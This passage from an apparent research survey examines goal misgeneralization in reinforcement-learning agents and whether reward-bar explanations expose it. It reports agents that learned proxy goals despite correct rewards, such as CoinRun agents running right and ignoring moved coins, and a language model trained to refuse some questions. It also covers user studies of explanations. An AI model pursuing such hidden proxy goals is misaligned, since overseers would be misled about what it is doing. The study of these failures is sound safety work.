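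A defender could even argue that the corridor agent wants the coin but is wrong about where it is. The explanation would then be true, because it correctly reports the agent's false expectation. The agent's behaviour alone may not rule this out. But the agent can see the coin in the next cell, and its estimate would stay the same wherever we put the coin. Most people who hear that an agent "expects more coin reward" will also wrongly predict that this agent goes to the coin.

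The defence does have a useful consequence. If a bar predicts a specific reward, we can let the agent act and see whether the reward arrives. For each component c, the test compares the prediction with the discounted reward that follows:

gap_c(s, a) = Q_c(s, a) − average of ( r_c,1 + γr_c,2 + γ²r_c,3 + … )

The average covers runs in which the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Every gap in the corridor is 0 when the coin is on cell 4. When the coin is on cell 0, the gaps are still 0 for an agent that tracks the coin, but for the agent that tracks the right-hand end, the gap is 8.1 − 0 = 8.1 for stepping right and 6.56 − 10 = −3.44 for stepping left. The tester has to force the step to the left because this agent would never take it.

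MacGlashan and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a trained lander in its normal environment and so discovered that its inputs did not track time. To expose a proxy, the tester has to repeat the comparison in conditions where the proxy and the reward diverge.

The tester has to record each reward component in the new conditions, and the reward function has to be correct there. The values must also describe the policy the agent actually follows. HRA's values don't, even in training, and drSARSA's include the effects of random exploration, so it makes sense to measure the gaps in training conditions first and then look for an increase in the new ones.

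A large gap shows that a prediction failed, but not why. An agent that falls into a pit misses the coin, just as an agent pursuing a proxy might. The tester should therefore record where the agent goes instead. If they suspect a particular proxy, they can train an additional prediction for it and give it a weight of zero in the total, so it does not affect the agent's choices. In the corridor, a prediction for reaching the right-hand end would stay accurate after the coin moved, while the coin prediction would fail.

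Averaging over corridors can hide the problem. Suppose the coin lies on cell 0 in one training corridor out of 100, and a network that ignores the coin fits its predictions to the rewards that follow. Its prediction for stepping right from cell 1 will settle at 0.99 × 8.1 = 8.02. Its average gap over all the corridors is then zero, but its prediction is wrong by 8.02 whenever the coin is on cell 0, so the tester has to look at those corridors separately.

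The check is also weaker for an agent with a separate actor. If the critic correctly predicts that the actor will walk past the coin, the gap is zero even though the actor is pursuing the wrong goal. A small gap is therefore reassuring only if the agent chooses its actions by comparing the values in the bars.

The hardest requirement is to find conditions in which the goal and the proxy lead to different behavior. Moving the coin is an obvious test for anyone who already suspects that the agent is just moving right. In a complex environment, nobody may think of the change that would reveal the proxy.

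### When revealing situations are rare

Training on a few of these situations does not necessarily remove the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse how rare they can be before an agent may ignore them. They use the word "level" for one layout of the environment, such as a corridor with the coin on a particular cell. For a policy π, a level θ and a reward function R, they write V^R(π; θ) for the expected discounted reward. The regret of a policy is how far it falls short of the best possible policy on that level:

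G^R(π; θ) = max V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ), where the maximum runs over all policies π′

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. The corridor with the coin on cell 4 is non-distinguishing because the shortest way to the right-hand end is also the shortest way to the coin. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy has regret greater than C under the true goal. With the coin on cell 0, a policy that goes to the right-hand end has a regret of 10, because it earns 0 when it could have earned 10.

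Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share after deployment. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. Real training stops before it reaches a perfect policy, so the analysis covers any policy whose average reward is within a small margin ε of the best.

The paper's first theorem assumes total rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no greater than ε, then some policy earns within ε of the best reward in training but pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment, where it falls short of the best true reward by more than βC. The proof constructs a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.

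Suppose the agent starts on cell 1 of the corridor and the coin lies on cell 0 in 1% of training levels. After scaling, the best policy earns 0.99 × 0.81 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.812 on average. A policy that always goes right earns 0.802. A designer who looks at average reward could easily accept this policy as nearly optimal. If the coin always lies on cell 0 after deployment, the always-right policy earns nothing.

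The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on how easily the network learns each goal.

The second theorem concerns training with minimax expected regret. An adversary chooses the levels on which the agent has the most regret, and training looks for a policy that minimizes this worst-case regret. Any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best true reward after deployment, whatever the mix of levels. This is because a policy that can observe the level could have no regret on any level, so a policy within ε of that optimum has at most ε regret on any mix. An agent that always goes right could not satisfy this objective, because the adversary would keep putting the coin on cell 0.

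This works without anyone knowing the proxy in advance, but the adversary must have access to levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and the reward must be reliable on those levels. The guarantee can also be weaker if the agent cannot fully observe the level.

The adversary has to maximize regret rather than minimize the agent's reward. When it minimized reward in a cheese maze, about 80% of its stored levels had no route to the cheese in most versions of the experiment, and the agents failed to learn even ordinary mazes. Unsolvable mazes cause no regret, because no policy can do better.

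### How rare is too rare in practice?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three kinds of small maze. Standard training, called domain randomization, drew levels from a fixed mix. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents on levels designed to separate the two goals.

| Task | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that standard training needed |
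|---|---|---|
| Find cheese, usually in the top left corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Find cheese, usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Collect keys to open chests | Collect too many keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels. They also scored high on the proxy goals, which the researchers had never used as a reward in training. This was therefore goal misgeneralization, not a capability failure.

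More training helped only a little. In the dish maze, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, standard training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. When the share was smaller, 1.5 billion steps of standard training did not match the results that most of the regret-based methods reached in 200 million.

One of those methods stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also edits the stored levels to create similar ones. In the corner maze, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while agents given standard training did not. ACCEL was robust in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000, but only when the researchers gave it the exact best possible reward for each level.

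The best possible reward is usually unknown outside a simple maze. A more realistic estimate is the highest reward the agent has ever earned on the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests. The agent rarely earned a high reward by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate understated its regret there.

The mouse agents did not always learn one goal for all situations. In a single maze, the researchers tested mice with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Some mice reached the cheese in most positions but not all. A tester who moves the cheese once and sees the mouse follow it could therefore miss the proxy goal.

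These results are good evidence that a correct reward and a high average score do not establish which goal an agent learned. They are weaker evidence of how often agents learn a proxy goal outside mazes designed to contain a tempting one. The experiments also did not test explanations directly, because the agents had separate actors and no reward bars.

The regret-based methods could also help explain an agent without retraining it. Searching for levels with high regret could suggest where to compare predicted and realized rewards, without anyone having to guess the proxy first. The search would need a simulator and a good estimate of the best possible reward. With a poor estimate, it could miss the levels that reveal the proxy, as the results with keys and chests suggest.

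## Experiments in which agents pursued the wrong goal

Several research groups have trained agents that behave like the corridor agent that heads for the right-hand end. This work began in 2022, when Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning and Shah and colleagues, who proposed the name goal misgeneralization, added examples from other kinds of system. Because these experiments show what each agent did when conditions changed, we can ask what a user would have learned from an explanation based on the agent's reward. None of the researchers drew reward bars for their agents, so the answers below are partly reconstructions.

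### A coin in the wrong place

CoinRun is a platform game that generates a new level for every episode. The agent starts at the left, sees only the pixels on the screen, and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end against a wall. When they put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, it still dodged enemies competently but generally ran to the end of the level.

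An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their agent missed the real coin less often than that, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that has a memory. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it collected coins mostly by chance.

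As in the corridor, a chart for this agent would have a single bar, for the coin. A user who relied on it would predict the agent's moves correctly only until someone moved the coin.

A small change in training greatly reduced the problem. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and higher percentages helped further. Some of the mazes built by Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed about 10%. In CoinRun, Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for their agent to collect coins anywhere. An explanation based on coin reward would have been the same for all these agents, though roughly true of some and false of others.

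### Cheese, gems and keys

In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues always put a piece of cheese in the top right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner. To their surprise, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner was no longer the cheese's exact location. An explanation based only on expected cheese reward would have seemed right on nearly every training level.

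In another version of the maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line, which was placed at random so that position gave no clue. In the test, it had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

The correct reward-based explanation is harder to identify here. In training, "line reward" and "yellow object reward" would both have been accurate names for the same bar. The first name would lead a user to expect the agent to choose the red line, and the second would lead them to expect the gem. The reward function had never been applied to gems, so it couldn't determine which name was better. Langosco and colleagues therefore count the choice as goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines rather than gems.

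A designer also cannot assume that agents generally follow colour. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the reverse of the gem result.

Their model of this process predicts an agent's preferences from the objects it trained on. It describes each object by a list φ, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each feature it lacks. A matrix S represents how readily the network learns to value each feature. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains fully on a goal object g, the value V it gives to another object is approximately:

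V(φ′) = V(φ_g) × (φ′ · SSᵀφ_g) / (φ_g · SSᵀφ_g)

Suppose S gives shape a weight of 2 and colour a weight of 1, with no interaction between features. For an agent trained on a red cross, the denominator is 2² + 1² = 5. A black cross shares only the shape, so its value is 4/5 of the red cross's value. A red ring shares only the colour, so its value is 1/5 of the red cross's value. The agent will usually choose the black cross over the red ring, although it was never rewarded for choosing either. If the weights were reversed, it would usually choose the ring.

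Brown and Young also trained agents on two goals in sequence. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage, even if they played no part in the second. Suppose a designer retrains a diamond-seeking agent to seek crosses, and it later makes a detour to a diamond. The current reward function doesn't include diamonds, so an explanation based on it could not account for the detour. The experiments used one type of network and one training algorithm, with a single training run for each agent.

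The third game was Keys and Chests, in which only opening a chest earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detours delayed its reward. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. A chart with no bar for keys would show even this behavior as the pursuit of chests.

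### When the actor and the critic disagree

The most direct evidence about reward-based explanations comes from a closer look at the CoinRun agent. Its actor and critic share the network that processes the image but have separate outputs. An explanation of this agent based on the reward it expects would use the critic's output.

Langosco and colleagues first tested what the critic responds to. They collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and compared the critic's average estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels most affected the estimate, and the wall at the end stood out at least as much as the coin.

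The critic had therefore learned to use the end of the level to predict the coin reward. At the end of a test level without a coin there, it would predict a large reward and the agent would receive nothing. The corridor agent showed the same kind of gap between predicted and actual reward.

The researchers then tested whether the actor was pursuing what the critic valued. They changed the wall at the end so that the agent could walk through it. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. An actor with the same goal should have stopped there, or come back after passing through. Instead, the agent kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

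| Possible goal | What the critic should value most | What the actor should do at the permeable wall |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Places near the coin, wherever it is | Turn back if the coin is behind it |
| Reach the wall | The spot just before the wall, with or without a coin | Stay there or return |
| Move right | Places as far right as possible | Walk through |
| **Result** | The spot just before the wall, with or without a coin | Walked through |

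The critic's estimates fit the goal of reaching the wall, and the actor's behaviour fits the goal of moving right. Neither fits the goal of getting the coin, the only thing the designers rewarded. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

If a user explained the agent's run through a test level by the critic's estimates, the explanation would describe neither the specified reward nor what the actor pursues. Far from the wall, the estimates rise towards the right, so the explanation would be that the agent runs right because it expects more coin reward there. This predicts the movement correctly, but the coin doesn't drive the estimates, and the actor isn't aiming for the place where they are highest. At the wall, even the prediction is wrong, because the estimates favour staying and the agent leaves.

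The two goals can be told apart only where they lead to different actions, which they never did on the training levels, so a test had to use different levels. The permeable wall is arguably a very strange test, though. Every successful training episode ended at the coin, so the agent had no experience of the space beyond the wall, and a difference between the goals there may not mean much elsewhere. The result also comes from only one game.

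Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue a proxy even if its critic had learned the true value of every state, much as the corridor agent's critic tracked the coin while its actor did not. A developer who tested only the critic's value estimates would miss the actor's pursuit of the proxy.

### Why the two parts can learn different things

An actor and a critic need different information because the actor chooses actions while the critic predicts future reward. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To accept or reject a part, the actor needs only to detect whether it is defective. The critic also needs information about how many parts are left, because that affects the total future reward.

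They then measured what the actor and the critic learn when each has its own network. In agents trained on Procgen, the set of games that includes CoinRun, the critic's features carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in than a shared network's features did, and the actor's carried 20% less. The critic also specialized in how one moment leads to the next, while the actor's features carried almost no information about this.

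This offers a plausible reason for the disagreement in CoinRun. Running right is enough to choose good actions on the training levels, but predicting reward also requires knowing how close the end is, and the wall is a good landmark for that. However, Garcin and colleagues did not test for proxy goals, and the CoinRun agent's actor and critic shared most of their network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, describes such sharing as a source of interference, because features that are good for predicting reward can be poor for choosing actions. The CoinRun actor and critic disagreed despite this sharing, and whether separate networks would make disagreements more common is an open question.

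### An explanation of a CoinRun agent

Researchers had already explained a CoinRun agent by its value estimates. *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 article, examined a network trained on the original version of the game, in which the coin is at the end of each level. The article's method traces the critic's estimate back to features inside the network and highlights the objects in the image that raised or lowered that estimate. The highlighted objects included coins, enemies and deadly buzzsaw obstacles.

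The researchers tested part of this explanation by changing the network's weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws. The share of levels it failed because of a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. The feature they had identified was therefore a cause of the agent's behaviour.

They did not do the same for coins. The article describes a moment when the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. The error was too brief to affect what the agent did. It suggests that something resembling a coin could influence this critic, at least next to a wall, but it doesn't show that the actor was looking for coins.

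When other researchers later ran this network on levels where the coin had been moved, it ignored the coin and went to the end, as Langosco's agent did. Their test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the comparison is less direct, but this is still the closest thing to a real case of the problem. A careful explanation of the critic included the coin among the things that raised expected reward, and a reader could easily have concluded that the agent was trying to reach it. The explanation was more reliable about hazards, where the researchers who wrote it had changed the network and checked the behaviour.

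### Following a bad guide

The agent that visits coloured spheres, described in the first section, is valuable evidence because Shah and colleagues did not design it to fail. Different researchers had built it to learn by watching others. During training, the expert bot sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent had to remember the rest of the order. In the test, it kept following an "anti-expert" that led it to the wrong spheres.

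Under a reward-based explanation, the agent goes to the next sphere because it expects the reward for a correct visit. Each penalty would have contradicted that within seconds, so a user who compared predicted and actual rewards could have caught the failure quickly. Finding the real goal would have taken more work, because the agent never earned any reward for following the bot and a chart of its rewards would not include one. The designers had also trained the network to predict where the bot was, which may have made the bot more prominent to the agent. An explanation limited to rewards would leave out this extra training signal.

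Shah and colleagues also built a small game in which an agent learned the wrong goal. The agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but an agent carrying one destroys the next monster it meets. One agent was trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on longer episodes collected shields no more often than a random agent once the monsters were gone.

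If someone split this reward into apples and monsters, the chart would probably show that the agent collects shields to avoid monster penalties. That is a good explanation while monsters are present. Once they are gone, the explanation would still cite the wrong reward, but a user could see the mistake because no monsters would be left on the screen. The coin bar on a training level gives the user no such visible evidence of a mistake.

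### Examples from language models

Goal misgeneralization can also occur without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an early large language model, ten worked examples of a simple task. In each one, the computer evaluates an expression such as *x* + *y* − 3 after asking the user for the values of the two unknowns. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked for 6 + 2, which has none, it first replied, "What's 6?", even though its instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known.

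Gopher behaved as if it had to ask at least one question before answering, which was consistent with all ten examples in its prompt. It learned this habit from the prompt, without reinforcement learning or any change to its weights, so there was no reward that could explain the habit. To find the cause, a developer would have to look at what the examples had in common.

A more recent experiment does use reward. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions in one of two roles. As "Alice", it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob", it did the reverse. At first the model adopted each role about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers to questions labelled A, but not for using either name.

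The model learned to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to 0. The explanation that it answers "because correct answers earn reward" fits everything it did during this training, but it doesn't fit the model's behaviour on questions labelled B, which it could still answer correctly.

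The researchers built this failure into the model deliberately, so the experiment says nothing about how often such failures arise by themselves. Their mathematical analysis is more general and helps explain why a correct reward may not select the intended goal. It treats an agent as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has a weight w_i and earns an average reward r_i in training. The weights come from adjustable scores η_i:

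w_i = exp(η_i) / Σ exp(η_j)

If training follows the gradient of the average reward r̄, each score changes at the rate w_i(r_i − r̄). Imagine a CoinRun agent that starts as a mixture of three policies:

| Policy | Starting weight | Reward in training | Rate of change of its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 × (10 − 5) = +1 |
| Run to the right | 0.3 | 10 | 0.3 × (10 − 5) = +1.5 |
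| Stand still | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × (0 − 5) = −2.5 |

The policy of running right gains weight faster than the policy of going to the coin, although both earn the full reward. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, among policies with the highest reward, one that starts with more weight keeps increasing its relative lead. Training removes the policy of standing still, but it never favours going to the coin over running right. In this model, which of these two prevails depends on how likely each was at the start. Real training also changes the policies themselves, so the model simplifies how an agent acquires a goal.

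### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have run reward decomposition on an agent known to have misgeneralized, so the evidence on whether reward bars hide a wrongly learned goal is indirect. It consists of agents that pursued proxies despite a correct reward, and one critic whose estimates matched neither the reward nor the actor's behaviour.

The experiments are also not a direct test because of the kind of agent they used. The CoinRun and maze agents all had a separate actor, and Brown and Young list agents that act on Q-values as an important case for future work. The disagreement found in CoinRun could not arise in the same form in such agents, though the bars could still fail to reveal a proxy.

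The game with apples, monsters and shields suits the test better than CoinRun, which has only one reward and so nothing to decompose. Researchers could train one agent with drQ on short episodes and another on long ones, then check whether only the first keeps collecting shields after the monsters have gone. They could also compare the two agents' bars with and without monsters present. If the bars look alike while monsters are present, users couldn't tell from them that the agents were trained differently. If the first agent's monster bar still favours shields once the monsters are gone, an attentive user could notice the fault.

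The result would also depend on who reads the chart, since an expert might notice a bar for monsters when there are none, which another user might miss. None of these experiments has produced a drQ agent that misgeneralizes, so researchers would have to do that first.

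## What people infer about an agent's goal from explanations

Researchers have run dozens of user studies on explanations of agents. When they ask participants about an agent's goal, they usually score the answers against the reward they trained the agent on. For the CoinRun agent, that would make "it wants the coin" correct and "it runs to the end of the level" wrong. Participants can therefore score well by working out what the designer rewarded, whether or not the agent pursues it.

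### Describing how an agent decides

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people with no background in AI. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four parts of the map at each of 14 decision points. Participants guessed the target, then saw what the agent did. One group saw nothing more, while the others saw reward bars for six types of reward, saliency maps of the inputs that mattered, or both. At the end, everyone described in their own words how the agent made its decisions.

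People who saw both bars and maps gave better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = .005; if the explanations made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise in about one study in 200). People who saw bars, with or without maps, also did better than those who did not (p = .012). The evidence that maps helped was weaker (p = .086).

The researchers scored each description against a list of concepts. Four basic concepts were worth 25% each, including that the agent tries to maximize its score. Participants lost a little for errors, such as saying that the agent tried to preserve its own health. By scoring this way, the researchers treated the designer's objective as the agent's. If the agent had learned to protect its health because this usually went along with a high score, a participant who noticed would have lost marks for saying so.

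Of the 46 people who mentioned score maximization, 36 had seen reward bars. The bars may have helped them understand the agent, but the tutorial had also described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, and anyone who repeated that idea earned a quarter of the marks. The researchers' assumption may have been true, since the agent played well and nothing suggests that it pursued a proxy, but their grading of the answers could not have shown it to be false.

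Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed a fault in the agent's value estimates. The agent expected heavy penalties for damaging friendly units even when it was attacking an enemy, although after training it never seemed to attack a friendly unit unless it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues traced the error to the learning rule, a form of drSARSA, whose value estimates take into account the random attacks an agent makes while exploring. So non-experts can notice when an agent's bars don't match its behaviour, but only about one in eight of those who saw the bars did, and one of them thought the agent was "afraid" of what later maps might contain. This mismatch was also visible in ordinary play, whereas a bar for the coin can be accurate until someone moves the coin.

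Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. Participants did not improve over the 14 decisions. On three of them, the group shown both explanations did worst and the group shown neither did best, apparently because some people tried to consider everything they had seen. On another, everyone shown only reward bars guessed wrong. The agent's own health was crucial to that decision, and none of the six bars was named after it.

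### Ranking what an agent cares about

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* had 127 people judge simulated highway drivers and 159 judge agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. The agents had different rewards, and participants compared these in pairs, for example by judging whether a driver prioritized speed or the right-hand lane. Some participants saw short videos of the agents, and others saw still images with reward bars.

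The bars improved people's answers in both games. One driver earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. People who saw its bars ranked speed and lane changes correctly 44% or 55% of the time, depending on how the researchers chose the scenes. People who saw videos did so 18% or 26% of the time.

The researchers based the correct ranking of each driver's preferences on the size of its rewards. They realized that this would not work in Ms. Pac-Man, where an agent earned 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost. It still concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many. They therefore determined each Ms. Pac-Man agent's preferences by watching its Q-values and actions over several full games.

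That is a better standard because it depends on the agent and not only on its reward. It is also partly circular, since the reward bars show the same Q-values that the researchers consulted. A participant who picks the component with the tallest bar will tend to agree with the researchers, even if both are wrong about what drives the agent. The researchers suggest that reward bars may have been too well suited to the task.

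The agents also used HRA, so a tall bar for ghosts could reflect a ghost hunt the agent would never carry out. The researchers could have caught large errors of this kind by watching the agents play, but participants who saw a still image and a chart could not.

Finally, the questions did not offer a proxy goal as an answer. Participants read that one agent might care more about normal pills and another about power pills, and they could choose one component, the other, or both equally. Someone who suspected that an agent's real goal was to reach a corner of the maze could say so only in a comment, which did not count towards the score.

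In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) tested another kind of explanation in the highway environment. They forced the agent to take its second-best action, let it continue as usual for a few steps, and showed the result beside what it had actually done. In two studies, people who saw both these outcomes and reward bars ranked the agents' preferences better than people who saw only one of the two. As before, the agents used HRA and participants had to characterize the reward function.

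Combining the bars with the videos could help reveal a proxy in the right conditions. For example, when the coin is on cell 0, the bars for the corridor agent that tracks the right-hand end favour stepping right, but a video of the forced step left would show the agent reaching the coin at once. With the coin in its training position, the bars and the videos would agree.

Some researchers have judged people's answers against the agents' behaviour alone. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) asked people to compare Pac-Man agents and based the correct answers on each agent's average score and survival time. An agent trained to fear ghosts survived for about 6,490 steps on average, compared with about 700 for each of the other two, but it had the lowest score. These figures would be a fair standard even if the agents had learned objectives that differed from their training rewards.

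### Guessing the training reward

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, want researchers to test what people can do with an explanation, not just ask how satisfied they are with it. One test they propose is goal prediction, in which people use an explanation to pick an agent's goal from a list. Gyevnar and Towers equate that goal with maximizing the reward the agent trained on.

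In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how well 100 people could identify the goals of four Ms. Pac-Man agents from explanations. One agent earned a reward of 1 for each normal pill, and another earned 1 for each power pill or ghost. The third earned 0.5 for every step it stayed alive. The fourth lost 0.5 for every step, which encouraged it to die quickly. Each participant answered four questions about each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

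| Explanation | Correct overall | Correct when "unconfident" | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 31.2% | 60.3% |
| Summary of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 30.6% | 35.5% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 28.6% | 20.8% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 16.9% | 24.4% |

People's confidence was a reasonable guide to their accuracy only for the videos. People who were very confident after reading a description of the next action did worse than chance, although each figure in the last two columns comes from fewer than 100 answers. People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy.

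The summary of expected rewards is the closest of the four explanations to reward bars. A chart and a short text show how much reward the agent expects at each future step, without splitting the reward into types. People identified the agent that was trying to die 50.5% of the time, but averaged only about 30% for the other three agents. Towers and colleagues' explanation is that only that agent expected negative rewards, so people could identify it from the sign alone.

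But the sign comes from the designer's reward. If training had gone wrong and this agent had learned to stay alive, it would still lose 0.5 at every step, and an accurate summary would still show a row of negative numbers. Most people who relied on the sign would answer that the agent was trying to die, and the researchers would mark that answer correct.

The videos did better, probably because they showed behaviour, but even with them many people confused goals that lead to similar play. Participants often thought that the agent collecting normal pills was pursuing power pills and ghosts. With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents.

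People may also have preferred goals that seemed sensible to them. After reading about an agent's next action, they chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, although it was the correct goal in only 100 of the 400. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive than trying to die. A similar preference would lead people to assume that an agent in a game full of coins wants coins.

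Towers and colleagues describe the training reward as an "objective ground truth". They report that the agents sometimes acted in ways that did not serve their supposed goals, and that some participants found the explanations or the task confusing. Low accuracy could therefore come from unclear explanations, imperfectly trained agents, or both.

### Finding a planted fault

Researchers can avoid relying on the reward by building a fault into an agent and asking people to find it. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson, Khanna and colleagues trained two agents to play Space Invaders about equally well, but hid one agent's own ship from it. They told 60 people that one agent had a faulty sensor, then asked them which agent it was and which of four objects it could not see.

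Half of the participants saw generated images of the game with small changes that would have made the agent act differently. In the faulty agent's images, the ship never moved. Before seeing the images, 57% of this group picked the faulty agent from videos, and afterwards 90% did. The share who identified both the agent and its fault rose from 0% to 60%.

The other half of the participants saw the most similar real game image in which the agent had acted differently. The share who picked the faulty agent fell from 63% to 47%, a drop that could be due to chance. Only 17% found the exact fault, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. Many of the real images differed from the original scene in several irrelevant ways, and participants found these images confusing.

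These results show that an explanation can reveal a fault that people miss when they watch an agent play. But the participants knew that one agent was faulty, and they had only four possible faults to choose from. Someone checking an agent with a proxy goal would have neither advantage. The researchers also put the fault in what the agent could see, not in the goal they gave it.

A small survey in Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, involved something closer to a proxy. The researchers trained agents to imitate an expert Breakout player. For one agent, they added pixels at the top of the screen that showed the expert's most likely action. A control agent saw random pixels there. The two agents played almost identically, but the first could rely on hints that a real game would not provide.

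The researchers asked 31 students which agent had the more robust strategy. After watching plain videos, 48% chose the agent with the hints and 36% the control. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 26% chose the agent with the hints and 58% the control. About two-thirds now said the agent with the hints relied mainly on the hint pixels. No separate group watched the plain videos twice, so part of the change could come from a second viewing.

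The hints resemble the wall in CoinRun because both were cues that worked only in training. Reward bars would have had no label for the hints because the designer attached no reward to them. The maps worked much better here than in the study by Towers and colleagues, probably because the students only had to notice that an odd patch of pixels was lit up. The Ms. Pac-Man players had the much harder task of inferring a goal from the objects an agent responded to.

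*ASQ-IT* (2023) gave driving agents faults that changed their behaviour after a certain trigger. One agent began trying to collide with other cars. Another began to favour a particular lane, and participants had to pick its trigger from four options and describe the change in behaviour. They could search for clips of the agent by specifying what should happen in them. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) reports that searching helped people identify faulty behaviour, but only after they had tested their ideas. People who watched a fixed selection of clips had more correct ideas at the start.

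Some explanations look useful but don't help people find faults. In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) showed 60 people crashes by a simulated car. They told everyone which earlier actions could have been different, but told only one of the two groups what the car should have done instead. Both groups then diagnosed new crashes without an explanation.

The first group identified the right action in 42.59% of cases and the second in 42.22%. They found a way to prevent the crash in 17.03% and 18.5% of cases, respectively. The extra information made no significant difference, but the people who received it felt more confident and rated their explanations as more useful. Because every participant saw some explanation, the study does not show whether either kind was better than no explanation.

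In this study, the researchers defined a crash as a failure and chose test cases in which exactly one alternative sequence of actions would have avoided it. This made scoring clear, but a person could answer every question correctly without knowing what the car was trying to do.

### Testing reward bars on a known proxy goal

To find out whether people can detect a proxy goal, researchers have to score participants' answers against what the agent does when the proxy and the reward favor different actions. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) did this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*. Their agent trained in a small building, always starting in the same room. Participants watched ten videos and then predicted what the agent would do when it started in a different room, where it performed poorly.

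In one study, people watched videos of an agent, then tried to pick its real behaviour from three clips and predict whether it would reach its target. Some saw ordinary runs or runs containing the moments when the agent was most certain of its action. Others saw what the agent did after a second program had steered it to unusual places, and these videos led to better answers on one of the two tasks. The researchers did not test explanations based on reward.

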